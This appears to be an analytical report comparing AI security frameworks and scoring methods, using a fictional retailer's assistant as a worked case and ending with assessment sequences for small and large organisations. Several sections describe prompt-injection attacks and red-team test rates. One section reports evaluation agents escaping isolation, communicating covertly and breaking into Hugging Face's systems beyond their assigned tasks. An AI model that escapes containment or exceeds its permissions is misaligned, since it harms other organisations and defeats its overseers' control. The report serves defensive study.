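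The labels are still useful for a system built by one company. Nobody is likely to publish a record of attacks on the retailer's own assistant, so evidence about the technique may be the best public evidence, though the retailer has to be careful about how much it infers from it. In CISA's decision tree, active exploitation raises finding A from Attend to Act if the impact is high. If every "realized" technique counted as active exploitation, every similar prompt injection flaw would move to Act, including flaws in assistants that no attacker has noticed. The label works better as a tie-breaker between flaws that could do similar harm.

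### OWASP's appendix and the larger crosswalk

In the 2025 edition of the LLM list, OWASP put links to other frameworks under each entry. The 2026 edition has a single appendix instead. According to Invicti, it maps all ten risks to nine frameworks, which have different purposes, and names the version of each framework.

| What a link leads to | Frameworks |
|---|---|
| Attack techniques | MITRE ATLAS, MITRE ATT&CK |
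| Weaknesses in software | MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) |
| Other lists of risks | NIST AI 600-1, OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, OWASP GenAI Data Security |
| Outcomes for managing AI risk | NIST AI Risk Management Framework |
| Controls | Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix |
| A scoring method | OWASP AIVSS |

Three of the nine frameworks are OWASP's own, although SC Media calls all nine external in an article produced with the OWASP project. Agreement between those three and the LLM list is therefore weak evidence that outsiders see the risks the same way. AIVSS is also an unusual framework to map to, because it is a scoring method and a link to it does not provide a score. The retailer would still have to score the flaw under CVSS and rate the ten agent factors itself.

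The appendix does not include NIST's Cybersecurity Framework or the draft Cyber AI Profile based on it. A retailer that organises its security programme around the framework's outcomes needs another mapping.

OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including the EU AI Act and standards from NIST and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The crosswalk is a separate open-source project that OWASP listed among its resources on 1 September. An earlier description, pkgstats' *GenAI Security Crosswalk*, gives 41 vulnerabilities and 20 frameworks, including SOC 2, an audit scheme for service companies, and FedRAMP, which the US government uses to approve cloud services.

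The crosswalk has become more useful as it has grown, but also harder to check. It went from 41 vulnerabilities and 20 frameworks to 51 and 25, which raised the number of vulnerability-framework pairs from 820 to 1,275. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each pair would need more than 200 hours, and would have to repeat some of the work whenever a framework changed.

pkgstats also describes a web application in which a company selects the frameworks it implements and sees its gaps within a minute. That is a quick way to find a vulnerability that no selected framework covers. It is a poor way to show that a vulnerability is under control, since a retailer can follow a framework on access control and still have an unlimited refund tool. Users can upload results from security tools to check the answer, which would give better evidence if the tools tested the refund limit itself.

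### Weaknesses and controls as targets

The CWE list and the AI Controls Matrix suit different people. CWE is a catalogue of types of flaw, such as missing authorisation, and developers use its numbers to describe what is wrong with a program. Flaws in particular products are listed separately, as CVE entries.

The AI Controls Matrix lists what an organisation should do. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that publishes cloud security guidance, released the first version in July 2025 with 243 control objectives in 18 domains. An auditor can ask for evidence that a company meets each objective. Linking a risk to CWE helps a developer find its cause, while linking it to the matrix helps a compliance team find a remedy or the person responsible for it.

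In *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) mapped OWASP's ten LLM risks to CWE. They matched each risk to a category of traditional web attack, then searched CWE using its hierarchy, keywords and filters. They judged candidate entries by their descriptions, consequences and operational context. They also used the mapping to guide the search terms and selection criteria for their review of earlier research.

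The study appeared in September 2026 but uses OWASP's 2025 list. The table adds the 2026 codes.

| OWASP risk | 2025 code | 2026 code | Linked weaknesses (CWE number) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | LLM01 | LLM01 | Cross-site scripting (79), SQL injection (89), code injection (94), command injection (77), unsafe input to an LLM prompt (1427) |
| Sensitive information disclosure | LLM02 | LLM02 | Exposure of sensitive information (200) |
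| Supply chain | LLM03 | LLM04 | Functions from an untrusted source (829), code downloaded without an integrity check (494) |
| Data and model poisoning | LLM04 | LLM05 | Insufficient checks that data are authentic (345), faulty signature checks (347) |
| Improper output handling | LLM05 | LLM10 | Faulty encoding of output (116), unsafe loading of stored objects (502) |
| Excessive agency | LLM06 | LLM03 | Missing authorisation (862), missing authentication for a critical function (306) |
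| System prompt leakage, now hidden context exposure | LLM07 | LLM08 | Exposure of sensitive information (200) |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | LLM08 | LLM09 | Observable differences in responses (203) or timing (208) |
| Misinformation | LLM09 | LLM07 | None |
| Unbounded consumption | LLM10 | LLM06 | Uncontrolled use of resources (400), excessive looping (834) |

The mapping has 19 links to 18 weaknesses because CWE-200 is linked to both sensitive information disclosure and system prompt leakage. A developer with a flaw filed under CWE-200 therefore cannot tell from the number alone which of the two risks it belongs to.

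Finding D is also difficult to trace back. CWE-494 (missing integrity checks) maps to the OWASP entry for supply chain, but CWE-347 (faulty signature checks) maps to data and model poisoning. Neither weakness fits exactly. CWE-494 concerns code, and the adapter is a file of trained values. CWE-347 concerns checking a signature, and this adapter has none. Two careful developers could therefore put the same file under different OWASP entries.

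The five links for prompt injection show that the attacks work in similar ways, but not all the remedies transfer. Parameterised queries stop SQL injection but, as David C argued, language models have no equivalent. The comparison serves Singh and colleagues' aim of showing how LLMs revive and amplify web attacks, because an injected model could produce a malicious database command. A developer who used the comparison as a guide to fixes would secure the database but leave the model open to manipulation.

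Singh and colleagues found no direct CWE equivalent for misinformation, a risk they attribute to how LLMs generate text rather than to a classic software flaw. CWE-1426, which covers inadequate validation of a generative AI component's output, comes close if a program acts on a wrong answer, but fits less well if the retailer's staff read the answer and believe it. A company that tracked only CWE numbers would have trouble recording finding C.

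### Excessive agency from risk to control

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines the risk as damaging actions that result from unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model outputs, whatever caused the model to malfunction. Finding B fits this definition because the assistant can issue any refund without approval. The appendix maps excessive agency to several kinds of target. Comparable mappings elsewhere show what a team loses by relying on each kind.

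Information is first lost when the entry is mapped to an attack technique. *LLM Threat Coverage Atlas*, an unofficial map, links the 2025 entry to AML.T0053, in which an attacker uses an AI system's tools, and to ATT&CK's T1078, in which an attacker uses a valid account. Both techniques help the retailer imagine how someone might abuse the refund tool, but they don't cover an honest complaint that the assistant misreads, which is half of the problem in finding B. They also omit the size of the possible refund, because the technique is the same whether the limit is 50 dollars or 50,000.

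Singh and colleagues chose two weaknesses that concern checks on who may act. Missing authorisation would describe a refund tool that never checks whether a customer is entitled to the money, and missing authentication would describe one that accepts requests from anybody. But the retailer gave the assistant permission to issue refunds, and the payment software can identify the assistant correctly. CWE-250, running software with unnecessary privileges, is closer to describing the missing limit, but it doesn't cover the missing approval step, which is a matter of autonomy.

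Mapping to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework restores human oversight through outcome MAP 3.5, under which an organisation defines, assesses and documents its oversight processes. These could include refund approvals, but the retailer could also meet the outcome with a documented weekly review of refunds already paid, which might uncover fraud without preventing it.

The problem extends beyond NIST. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies and 12 regulatory and standards documents on accountability for LLM applications. It concludes that writers often call for human oversight without specifying who reviews a decision, what evidence they use and what authority they have to overrule it. For finding B, the retailer would have to supply those details. For example, it might let a member of the refunds team see the order history and reject any payment above 50 dollars.

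A control in the AI Controls Matrix brings the team closer to an action. Least privilege, which gives each account only the permissions it needs, seems an obvious choice, but it might be in place with no limit on the size of refunds. The assistant needs permission to issue refunds, so an auditor could reasonably mark the control as met after confirming that the assistant's account can do nothing else in the payment system.

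The retailer can prevent this by writing a test beside the control, such as requesting a $51 refund and confirming that the payment software holds it for approval. The test would show whether the control found through the crosswalk fixes finding B.

### Broad links and single codes

Mappings also fail when one framework is much more detailed than the other. *LLM Threat Coverage Atlas* maps its whole domain of prompt and input manipulation to two functions of the AI Risk Management Framework, Map and Measure, which contain 40 of the framework's 72 subcategories. The atlas labels its links as domain-level and advises users to check whether each link applies before scoring likelihood and impact. This check is necessary because the link rules out less than half of the subcategories the retailer could choose.

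Chaturvedi and colleagues also use broad groups. Their framework, LAAF, has four layers: provenance, application logic, human oversight, and governance and redress. They map the literature to the EU AI Act, NIST's framework and the ISO standard for managing AI, and align the security part with OWASP's 2025 list. The layers can help a company divide responsibility among a model supplier, its own developers and its managers, but they are too broad to help it choose between a refund limit and a spending cap. The researchers describe LAAF as a synthesis of the evidence they reviewed and have not validated it in use.

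Forcing each finding into one category causes the opposite problem. AWS's *OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications*, part of a sample project, requires each recorded risk to have exactly one OWASP code and the closest NIST subcategory. Finding A fits prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. If the retailer files it under prompt injection, a manager searching for data leaks will not see it.

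The closest subcategory can also be a poor match. For misinformation, AWS names fairness evaluations under MEASURE 2.11. A fairness evaluation could show that an assistant treats groups of customers differently, but it would not detect one that gives every customer the same wrong returns policy. The sample also recommends human review of high-severity outputs, which would be more useful for finding C.

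### Codes that change meaning

OWASP's codes are less stable than those in CWE or ATLAS because they contain each risk's rank. LLM06 has had a different meaning in each of the three editions, while CWE-862 means missing authorisation however it is ranked.

Leaving the edition year off an OWASP code can attach the wrong remedy to a risk without anyone noticing. The AWS sample stores the code without a year and links LLM10 to a budget rule that slows or suspends an agent. That rule fits the 2025 list, where LLM10 is unbounded consumption. In the 2026 list, LLM10 is improper output handling, and a spending rule does not stop a browser from running malicious code in a model's answer. Recording the edition with each code, as Respan advises, would avoid the mistake.

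People can make the same error even when working from the new list. Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* includes a table in which seven of the ten codes do not match OWASP's order. The table puts output handling at LLM06 and unbounded consumption at LLM10, although the article's text reports that output handling fell to tenth place.

Naming the version of each framework, as OWASP does in the appendix, makes such errors easier to find, but it doesn't keep a mapping current. NIST is revising the AI Risk Management Framework, and OWASP plans a version 1.0 of AIVSS, so links to the present versions will need another review. Laws change too. Chaturvedi and colleagues write that the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems have applied since 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment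 had moved those duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

### Why a link does not carry priority

Excessive agency is third on OWASP's 2026 list, near the top. The draft Cyber AI Profile places one of the outcomes that match finding B, deciding who is accountable for an AI system's actions, at level 3, the least urgent. The link between them can still be correct, because OWASP ranks a class of risk and NIST ranks an outcome for a security programme. The strength of 3 in the Secure Controls Framework's mapping describes how closely two entries match rather than their priority.

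Some entries have no single priority to carry over to another framework. Hidden context exposure is eighth on the 2026 list, but Invicti reports that OWASP's severity levels for it range from informational to critical. Leaking an instruction to be polite does little harm, while a leaked description of an internal tool could help an attacker take over a system.

A team might try to rank controls by giving each one the ranks of the risks it addresses. Suppose monitoring is linked to the risks ranked first, third and tenth, while refund approval is linked only to the risk ranked third.

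| Rule for inheriting a rank | Monitoring | Refund approval | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the highest-ranked risk | 1 | 3 | Monitoring |
| Average the ranks | 4.7 | 3 | Refund approval |

Neither rule accounts for how much either control would reduce the risk. The first ranks a control highly if it is broad enough to have even a weak link to prompt injection. The second ranks a control lower for also helping with a minor risk. If monitoring lost its link to the tenth risk, its average would improve from 4.7 to 2 and it would move ahead of refund approval, even though it would address one fewer risk.

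The retailer can avoid this by ranking the findings first and then using the crosswalk to look for fixes. The retailer may then see from the links that one change helps with several findings. For example, an approval step on refunds would limit the damage from both a misread complaint and hidden instructions that request money. If the retailer has checked that the step works in both cases, that may be a reason to add it sooner.

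## How the same findings rank under each framework

The unsigned model adapter (finding D) has the highest CVSS score of the retailer's five findings but shares last place in the matrix of likelihood and impact. The table compares the results, with a dash where a method cannot rank a finding.

| Method | A: hidden instructions | B: unlimited refunds | C: wrong answers | D: unsigned adapter | E: no spending cap |
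|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP LLM list 2026 (rank) | 1 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| CVSS 4.0 (0 to 10) | 8.7 | 8.7 | – | 9.2 | 8.7 or 0.0 |
| Microsoft's classes | Critical | Unclear | – | – | – |
| AIVSS 0.8 (0 to 10) | 9.4 | 9.4 | – | 9.6 | 9.4 or 5.3 |
| NIST's draft profile (most urgent level in Secure) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Likelihood × impact (1 to 25) | 10 | 12 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Expected yearly loss (dollars) | 200,000 | 80,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 |

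The last two rows use invented figures. The retailer expects 100 costly wrong answers a year at 300 dollars each (C), a tampered adapter once in fifty years at 2 million dollars (D), and a runaway bill of 40,000 dollars every other year (E). CISA's decision tree is not in the table because its result for finding A alone ranges from Track to Act.

### Why the orders differ

CVSS ranks finding D first because the assessor has to assume that someone has tampered with the adapter. The expected loss includes the chance of tampering, which the retailer puts at one in fifty a year. If the retailer learned that criminals had broken into the supplier's systems, the expected loss would rise steeply, but the CVSS base score would stay at 9.2.

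Finding E changes rank because the methods count different harms. Expected loss includes the full bill, while CVSS excludes it. Under CVSS, E ties with A and B only if the assistant also stops working.

CVSS and AIVSS cannot score Finding C because it involves no attacker. But it reaches level 1 in NIST's draft because NIST ranks outcomes instead of flaws.

OWASP ranks A far above C because the vote outweighed the incident records, which alone would put C ahead. The retailer's estimates also put A above C, but C would rank higher if leaks happened once in a hundred years instead of once in ten.

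Some of the disagreement comes only from how the scores are calculated. The matrix and the expected losses use the same estimates, yet E ranks third in the matrix and last by expected loss. Multiplying two ratings favours risks that are middling on both scales, so E (3 × 3 = 9) ranks above both C (5 × 1 = 5) and D (1 × 5 = 5).

Findings A and B are the top two in the OWASP order, the matrix and the expected losses. Under CVSS and AIVSS, only D scores higher, and only if someone has tampered with it. The retailer can therefore start on A and B without first deciding which framework is right.

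### Scope, and Cisco's case against short lists

A framework's scope determines which problems a team can find with it. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* that earlier frameworks each cover only part of the subject. Cisco's framework offers a single catalogue of attacks on AI systems and the harmful content those systems can produce.

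| Framework | What an assessment covers | Errors without an attacker | Harmful content, such as abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP LLM list | Applications built on a model | Yes | Very little |
| CVSS | One flaw | No | No |
| AIVSS | One flaw in one agent | Rarely | No |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | An organisation's security programme | Partly | No |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | An organisation and the people its AI affects | Yes | Yes |
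| MITRE ATLAS | Attacks on AI systems | No | No |
| FAIR | One loss scenario at a time | Yes | If it costs money |
| Cisco's framework | AI systems from data collection to incident response, and their suppliers | False content | Yes |

The retailer could score every flaw in its assistant and still not know that its finance department had bought another AI tool. Following the inventory outcomes in NIST's profile would uncover that tool. That profile would be little help if the assistant insulted a customer, but NIST's separate Generative AI Profile and Cisco's catalogue both have entries for abusive content.

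Cisco's catalogue has 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques for reaching them and 112 subtechniques, of which 25 are types of harmful content. Cisco leaves a fourth level, for the exact steps and tools of an attack, empty because these change too quickly. For finding A, a tester would start at the objective "goal hijacking", go down to indirect prompt injection, and find three variants to try: plain instructions, disguised instructions, and instructions that pass through several agents. The leak has a separate entry, which covers data that leaves through an agent's tools.

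The other findings fit Cisco's framework unevenly. It has an entry for misuse that inflates costs, which fits finding E when someone exploits it deliberately, and its list of supply-chain threats includes malicious adapters. Finding C matches "hallucinations / misinformation", although Cisco defines an objective as something an attacker wants, and an assistant can misstate a returns policy without any attacker. No entry obviously covers an assistant that overpays because it misread an honest complaint.

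Chang and colleagues criticise the OWASP lists for covering only the ten most prominent risks, with little on harmful content or the stages of a system's life. They also find that the lists give too little detail about how attacks appear in practice and are "difficult to operationalize from a mitigating controls perspective". The complaint about controls is weaker now than in December 2025, because the 2026 LLM list links its risks to a catalogue of controls. Infosecurity Magazine also reports that the list's advice on sensitive information disclosure comes in tiers, so companies can introduce the measures gradually. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that Cisco's own links from objectives to controls were incomplete in the first release.

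The comparison of frameworks somewhat favors Cisco's. It has seven criteria, including content safety, supply chain and "unified integration". Cisco's framework meets all seven in full, while MITRE ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy of attacks and the OWASP lists meet one each. Cisco built its framework around most of those criteria, so the result mainly confirms that the framework covers what Cisco designed it to cover.

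A short list has advantages over a catalogue. All five of the retailer's findings fit reasonably well among OWASP's ten entries, few enough for a developer to remember. Checking 112 subtechniques at ten minutes each would take almost 19 hours. A long catalogue is also harder to keep consistent. For example, OB-002 means data theft in one of Cisco's worked examples and jailbreaking in its appendix. Chang and colleagues themselves credit the OWASP lists with turning scattered research into categories that teams can test.

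The larger difference is that OWASP has already chosen which risks to put first, while Cisco tells organisations to select objectives according to their business, industry, legal duties and the risk they will accept. A bank with its own team of attack testers can do that and would probably want the extra detail, but a small retailer would still have more problems than it can fix and no order to fix them in.

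### A break-in that no outside attacker directed

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data sets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agents were in cybersecurity evaluations with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products. They bypassed the controls that separated them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems.

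OpenAI describes "dangerous actions that no human directed", and SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* also notes that there was no external adversary. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated were communicating with one another, and that about 700 joined the attack. It found that some agents joined despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. The counts are approximate because METR relied heavily on AI tools to read the records, and it says those tools are often unreliable.

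CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI concluded the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security. Alignment means that a model pursues the goals its developers intended. Most security frameworks assume that malicious intent comes from someone other than the model, so the incident is a useful test of their scope.

The findings most clearly match the entry on rogue agents, the last of the ten in the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications (OWASP, 2025). TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarizes the entry as covering "compromised or misaligned agents", and a misaligned agent can cause harm without an attacker. OWASP's LLM list fits less well. Its entry on excessive agency includes damaging actions whatever made the model malfunction, but it mostly concerns access that developers grant, and these agents took much of their access without permission.

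Attack catalogues can describe the break-in if the analyst treats the agent as the attacker. Deepwatch, a security company, did this in an alert that sorts the agent's actions by MITRE's tactics and techniques. Under "intrusion set", where an analyst would normally name a group of hackers, the alert lists an autonomous OpenAI evaluation agent. An assessor could also use CVSS, which has no metric for who the attacker is, to score the software flaws the agents exploited. Both approaches are useful to a defender at Hugging Face, who has to fix the same weaknesses whether the attacker is a person or a program. OpenAI could not use either approach to find out why its agents attacked another company.

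Cisco's catalogue is a poor match for that second problem, an agent that turns to a harmful plan by itself. "Goal hijacking" requires an attacker, and the entries on harmful content cover what a model produces rather than what it does. Cisco planned to add a separate catalogue for agents soon after the December 2025 report, which may close the gap.

NIST's frameworks accommodate the incident more easily because they do not depend on its cause. The AI Risk Management Framework includes harm to other organisations with or without an attack, although it gives little detail on agents. The Cyber AI Profile applies differently to each company. Hugging Face could use the Thwart area, which covers attacks that use AI, even though no attacker was using this AI. For OpenAI, the relevant outcomes include deciding who is accountable for an autonomous system's actions. The incident is a further reason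 to do that sooner than the draft's level 3 suggests.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also missed or failed to act on several warnings. According to OpenAI, an internal team saw unauthorised communication and internet access in late May, but the people who led the response to a related incident in early July did not recognise the significance of this activity. Risk lists and severity scores do not rank failures to pass a warning to the right person, so an organisation that used only these tools would miss this problem. The Cybersecurity Framework covers it under its Detect and Respond functions.

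Listing a problem in a framework does not prevent it, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) reports that its advisers still see no answer on which standards and controls the industry should adopt. The retailer's assistant is also very different from the research agents that OpenAI was testing for their ability to attack software. The assistant's closest connection to the incident is finding D, because platforms like Hugging Face are a common source of adapters. According to the SANS account, no public models were tampered with in this incident, but a signature would let the retailer check its own adapter file for tampering.

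### What each method demands in practice

The times below are rough estimates for one assistant of the retailer's size.

| Method | Time | Skill and data | Who uses the result | What makes it out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP lists | About a day | General software knowledge and a description of the system | Developers, architects and security teams | A new edition, every year or two so far |
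| CVSS | Under an hour per flaw | The user guide, written scoring rules and details of the flaw | Security staff and software vendors | A new tool or permission |
| AIVSS | Slightly more than CVSS | The same, plus knowledge of how the agent works | Teams that compare many agents | A change to the agent, or the next draft |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Weeks | Knowledge of the whole organisation | Managers and auditors | The next draft, which may drop the priorities |
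| Likelihood and impact matrix | One meeting | People who know the business | Managers | A change in the system or the business |
| Expected loss | Days to weeks | Skill in estimation, and loss records if there are any | Whoever sets the budget | New attacks, new tools or new costs |
| Cisco's catalogue or MITRE ATLAS | Days to plan the tests | Experience of attacking AI systems | Attack testers | New techniques |

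Who has to act on the findings may matter more than how accurate the method is. An engineer can build a refund limit but can't do much with an expected loss of 80,000 dollars. The finance director who has to pay for the limit can compare that loss with the price of the work, but can't use a score of 9.4.

Scores for a particular system usually go out of date faster than general lists of risks. If the retailer lets the assistant change delivery addresses, the CVSS and AIVSS scores for finding A may be wrong the same day, while OWASP's entry on prompt injection will still apply.

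Some surveys measure how prepared organisations are, not which framework they use. In Cisco's research, 29 per cent of companies considered themselves fully equipped against AI threats. HiddenLayer, which sells AI security products, reported in 2025 that 61 per cent of organisations deploying AI had no dedicated security strategy for it. Both companies benefit if customers feel unprepared. The OWASP GenAI Security Project has more than 30,000 members, which shows interest but not that their employers fix problems in the order OWASP ranks them. A useful survey would ask security teams which framework, if any, they used to choose the last three problems they fixed.

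### STRIDE-AI and the evidence from one case

Teams can also combine frameworks into a single procedure. *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) does this with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP LLM list. The assessor defines the scope, lists the assets, identifies threats, looks for vulnerabilities, attacks the system and reports what to fix first. A web tool locks each phase until the assessor has finished the previous one.

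The name comes from STRIDE, an established method for finding software threats under six headings: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz adapt each heading to AI. For example, tampering becomes poisoning data or models, and elevation of privilege becomes getting a model to ignore its safety training. None of the headings fits finding C.

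They tried the method on a chatbot that answered questions about a fictional company and read customer emails. They wrote 50 attack prompts, ten for each of five kinds of attack, and ran each one three times. About 80 per cent of the attacks worked. That fell to about 15 per cent after they stripped formatting code from retrieved documents and put labels around each email to mark it as a customer's text.

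A fall of 65 percentage points is very unlikely to be chance. Even if the three runs of each prompt count as one, the range for the final rate is roughly 8 to 27 per cent. Some of the published rates are not exact, since 85 per cent of 30 runs would be 25.5 attacks, but rounding cannot explain a fall that large.

The cause of the fall is less clear. The rate for attacks typed directly by a user fell from 70 to 10 per cent, although both changes, as described, apply only to retrieved text. Either the researchers also changed something else or the typed attacks reached the model by the same route as the emails. They did not compare STRIDE-AI with another method, so the study cannot show that the framework was responsible. A developer who had read only OWASP's first entry might also have labelled the emails. The six phases also end with a report, so they do not include the repair or the second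 test.

The remaining risk may be larger than the 15 per cent success rate suggests, because an attacker who makes ten independent attempts would have about an 80 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who knows about the labels could also word an attack to get around them. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz rate the remaining risk as Medium and acknowledge that one test system, running a small model (Llama-3-8b) with no real customer data, is weak evidence about other models or large companies.

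STRIDE-AI rated the chatbot's weakness 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact, for a risk score of 20 (Critical). The retailer's own matrix gives the similar finding A a score of 10. The scores depend on how likelihood is defined. In STRIDE-AI it mostly means how easy an attack is, while the retailer rated how often it expects a leak, and an easy attack can still be rare if few people try it.

One case is enough to show that a small team can complete the procedure, find a serious weakness and measure a repair. To test whether the procedure is better than a simpler one, researchers would need several teams to assess and repair the same systems, some using STRIDE-AI and some using only the OWASP list. The researchers would then attack all the repaired systems with prompts that none of the teams had seen.

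### A sequence for a small team

A retailer with two or three developers and no security department could work in this order:

1. List everything the assistant can read, change and send. Every later step depends on this list, and a forgotten tool means a missed risk.
2. Go through both OWASP lists as a checklist, ignoring the ranks, which reflect other people's systems. The entries help the team notice problems it has never met.
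3. Set the cheap limits immediately: a refund limit in the payment software, a spending cap with the model provider, and a ban on adapters whose origin nobody can confirm. Debating scores for these would take longer than fixing them.
4. Estimate the yearly loss from whatever remains, which here means A and C, and write down the range. Expected loss puts a leak and a wrong answer on the same scale, and the owner can compare it with the price of a repair.
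5. Where a full repair costs too much, take away a permission. If the retailer can't afford to separate the mail reader from customer records, for example, the mail software could refuse to send a customer's records to any address except the one on that customer's account. A stranger who fooled the model would then get much less out of it.
6. Attack the assistant with test emails before and after each change, and include some new ones each time. Old tests show whether a repair works, and new ones show whether it works only against attacks the team already knew. Repeat this whenever the model or its tools change.

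The team can leave CVSS out of this sequence but should still read the scores vendors publish for products it has bought, mainly to check for patches.

### A sequence for a large regulated organisation

A bank with 300 AI systems has more staff, but it also has to compare the work of many teams and explain its choices to a regulator.

1. Build an inventory of AI systems, including those inside purchased products, and name an owner for each. NIST's profile is useful here because it covers the whole organisation. Without an owner, no one has to act on a finding.
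2. Sort the systems by what they can do and whom they could harm. A tool that summarises meeting notes does not need the same assessment as an agent that moves money, and the bank can't examine all 300 closely.
3. For the most dangerous group, use the OWASP lists to identify risks, then ATLAS or Cisco's catalogue to plan attack tests. The lists keep the work focused, while the catalogues show which variants the testers have left out.
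4. Score the flaws with CVSS under written rules, and record AIVSS scores beside them for agents. Common rules make the scores from different teams comparable. AIVSS is still a draft, so a launch should not depend on it alone.
5. Turn the scores into actions with deadlines, using a decision tree like CISA's that also asks how important the system is. Otherwise, dozens of Critical findings will be tied, and each team will choose its own favourites.
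6. Estimate expected losses for the few largest risks, including errors that involve no attacker. This takes too long to do for every flaw, but senior managers need it to decide between a large repair and switching a system off.
7. Rehearse what happens when an agent does something that nobody told it to do. Staff should know who can stop it and where to report odd behaviour, since OpenAI's early warnings did not reach the people who needed them.
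8. Use a crosswalk to show regulators which controls answer which requirements, and record the version of every framework. This comes last because the links are useful as evidence of work the bank has done but give no guidance on what to do first.
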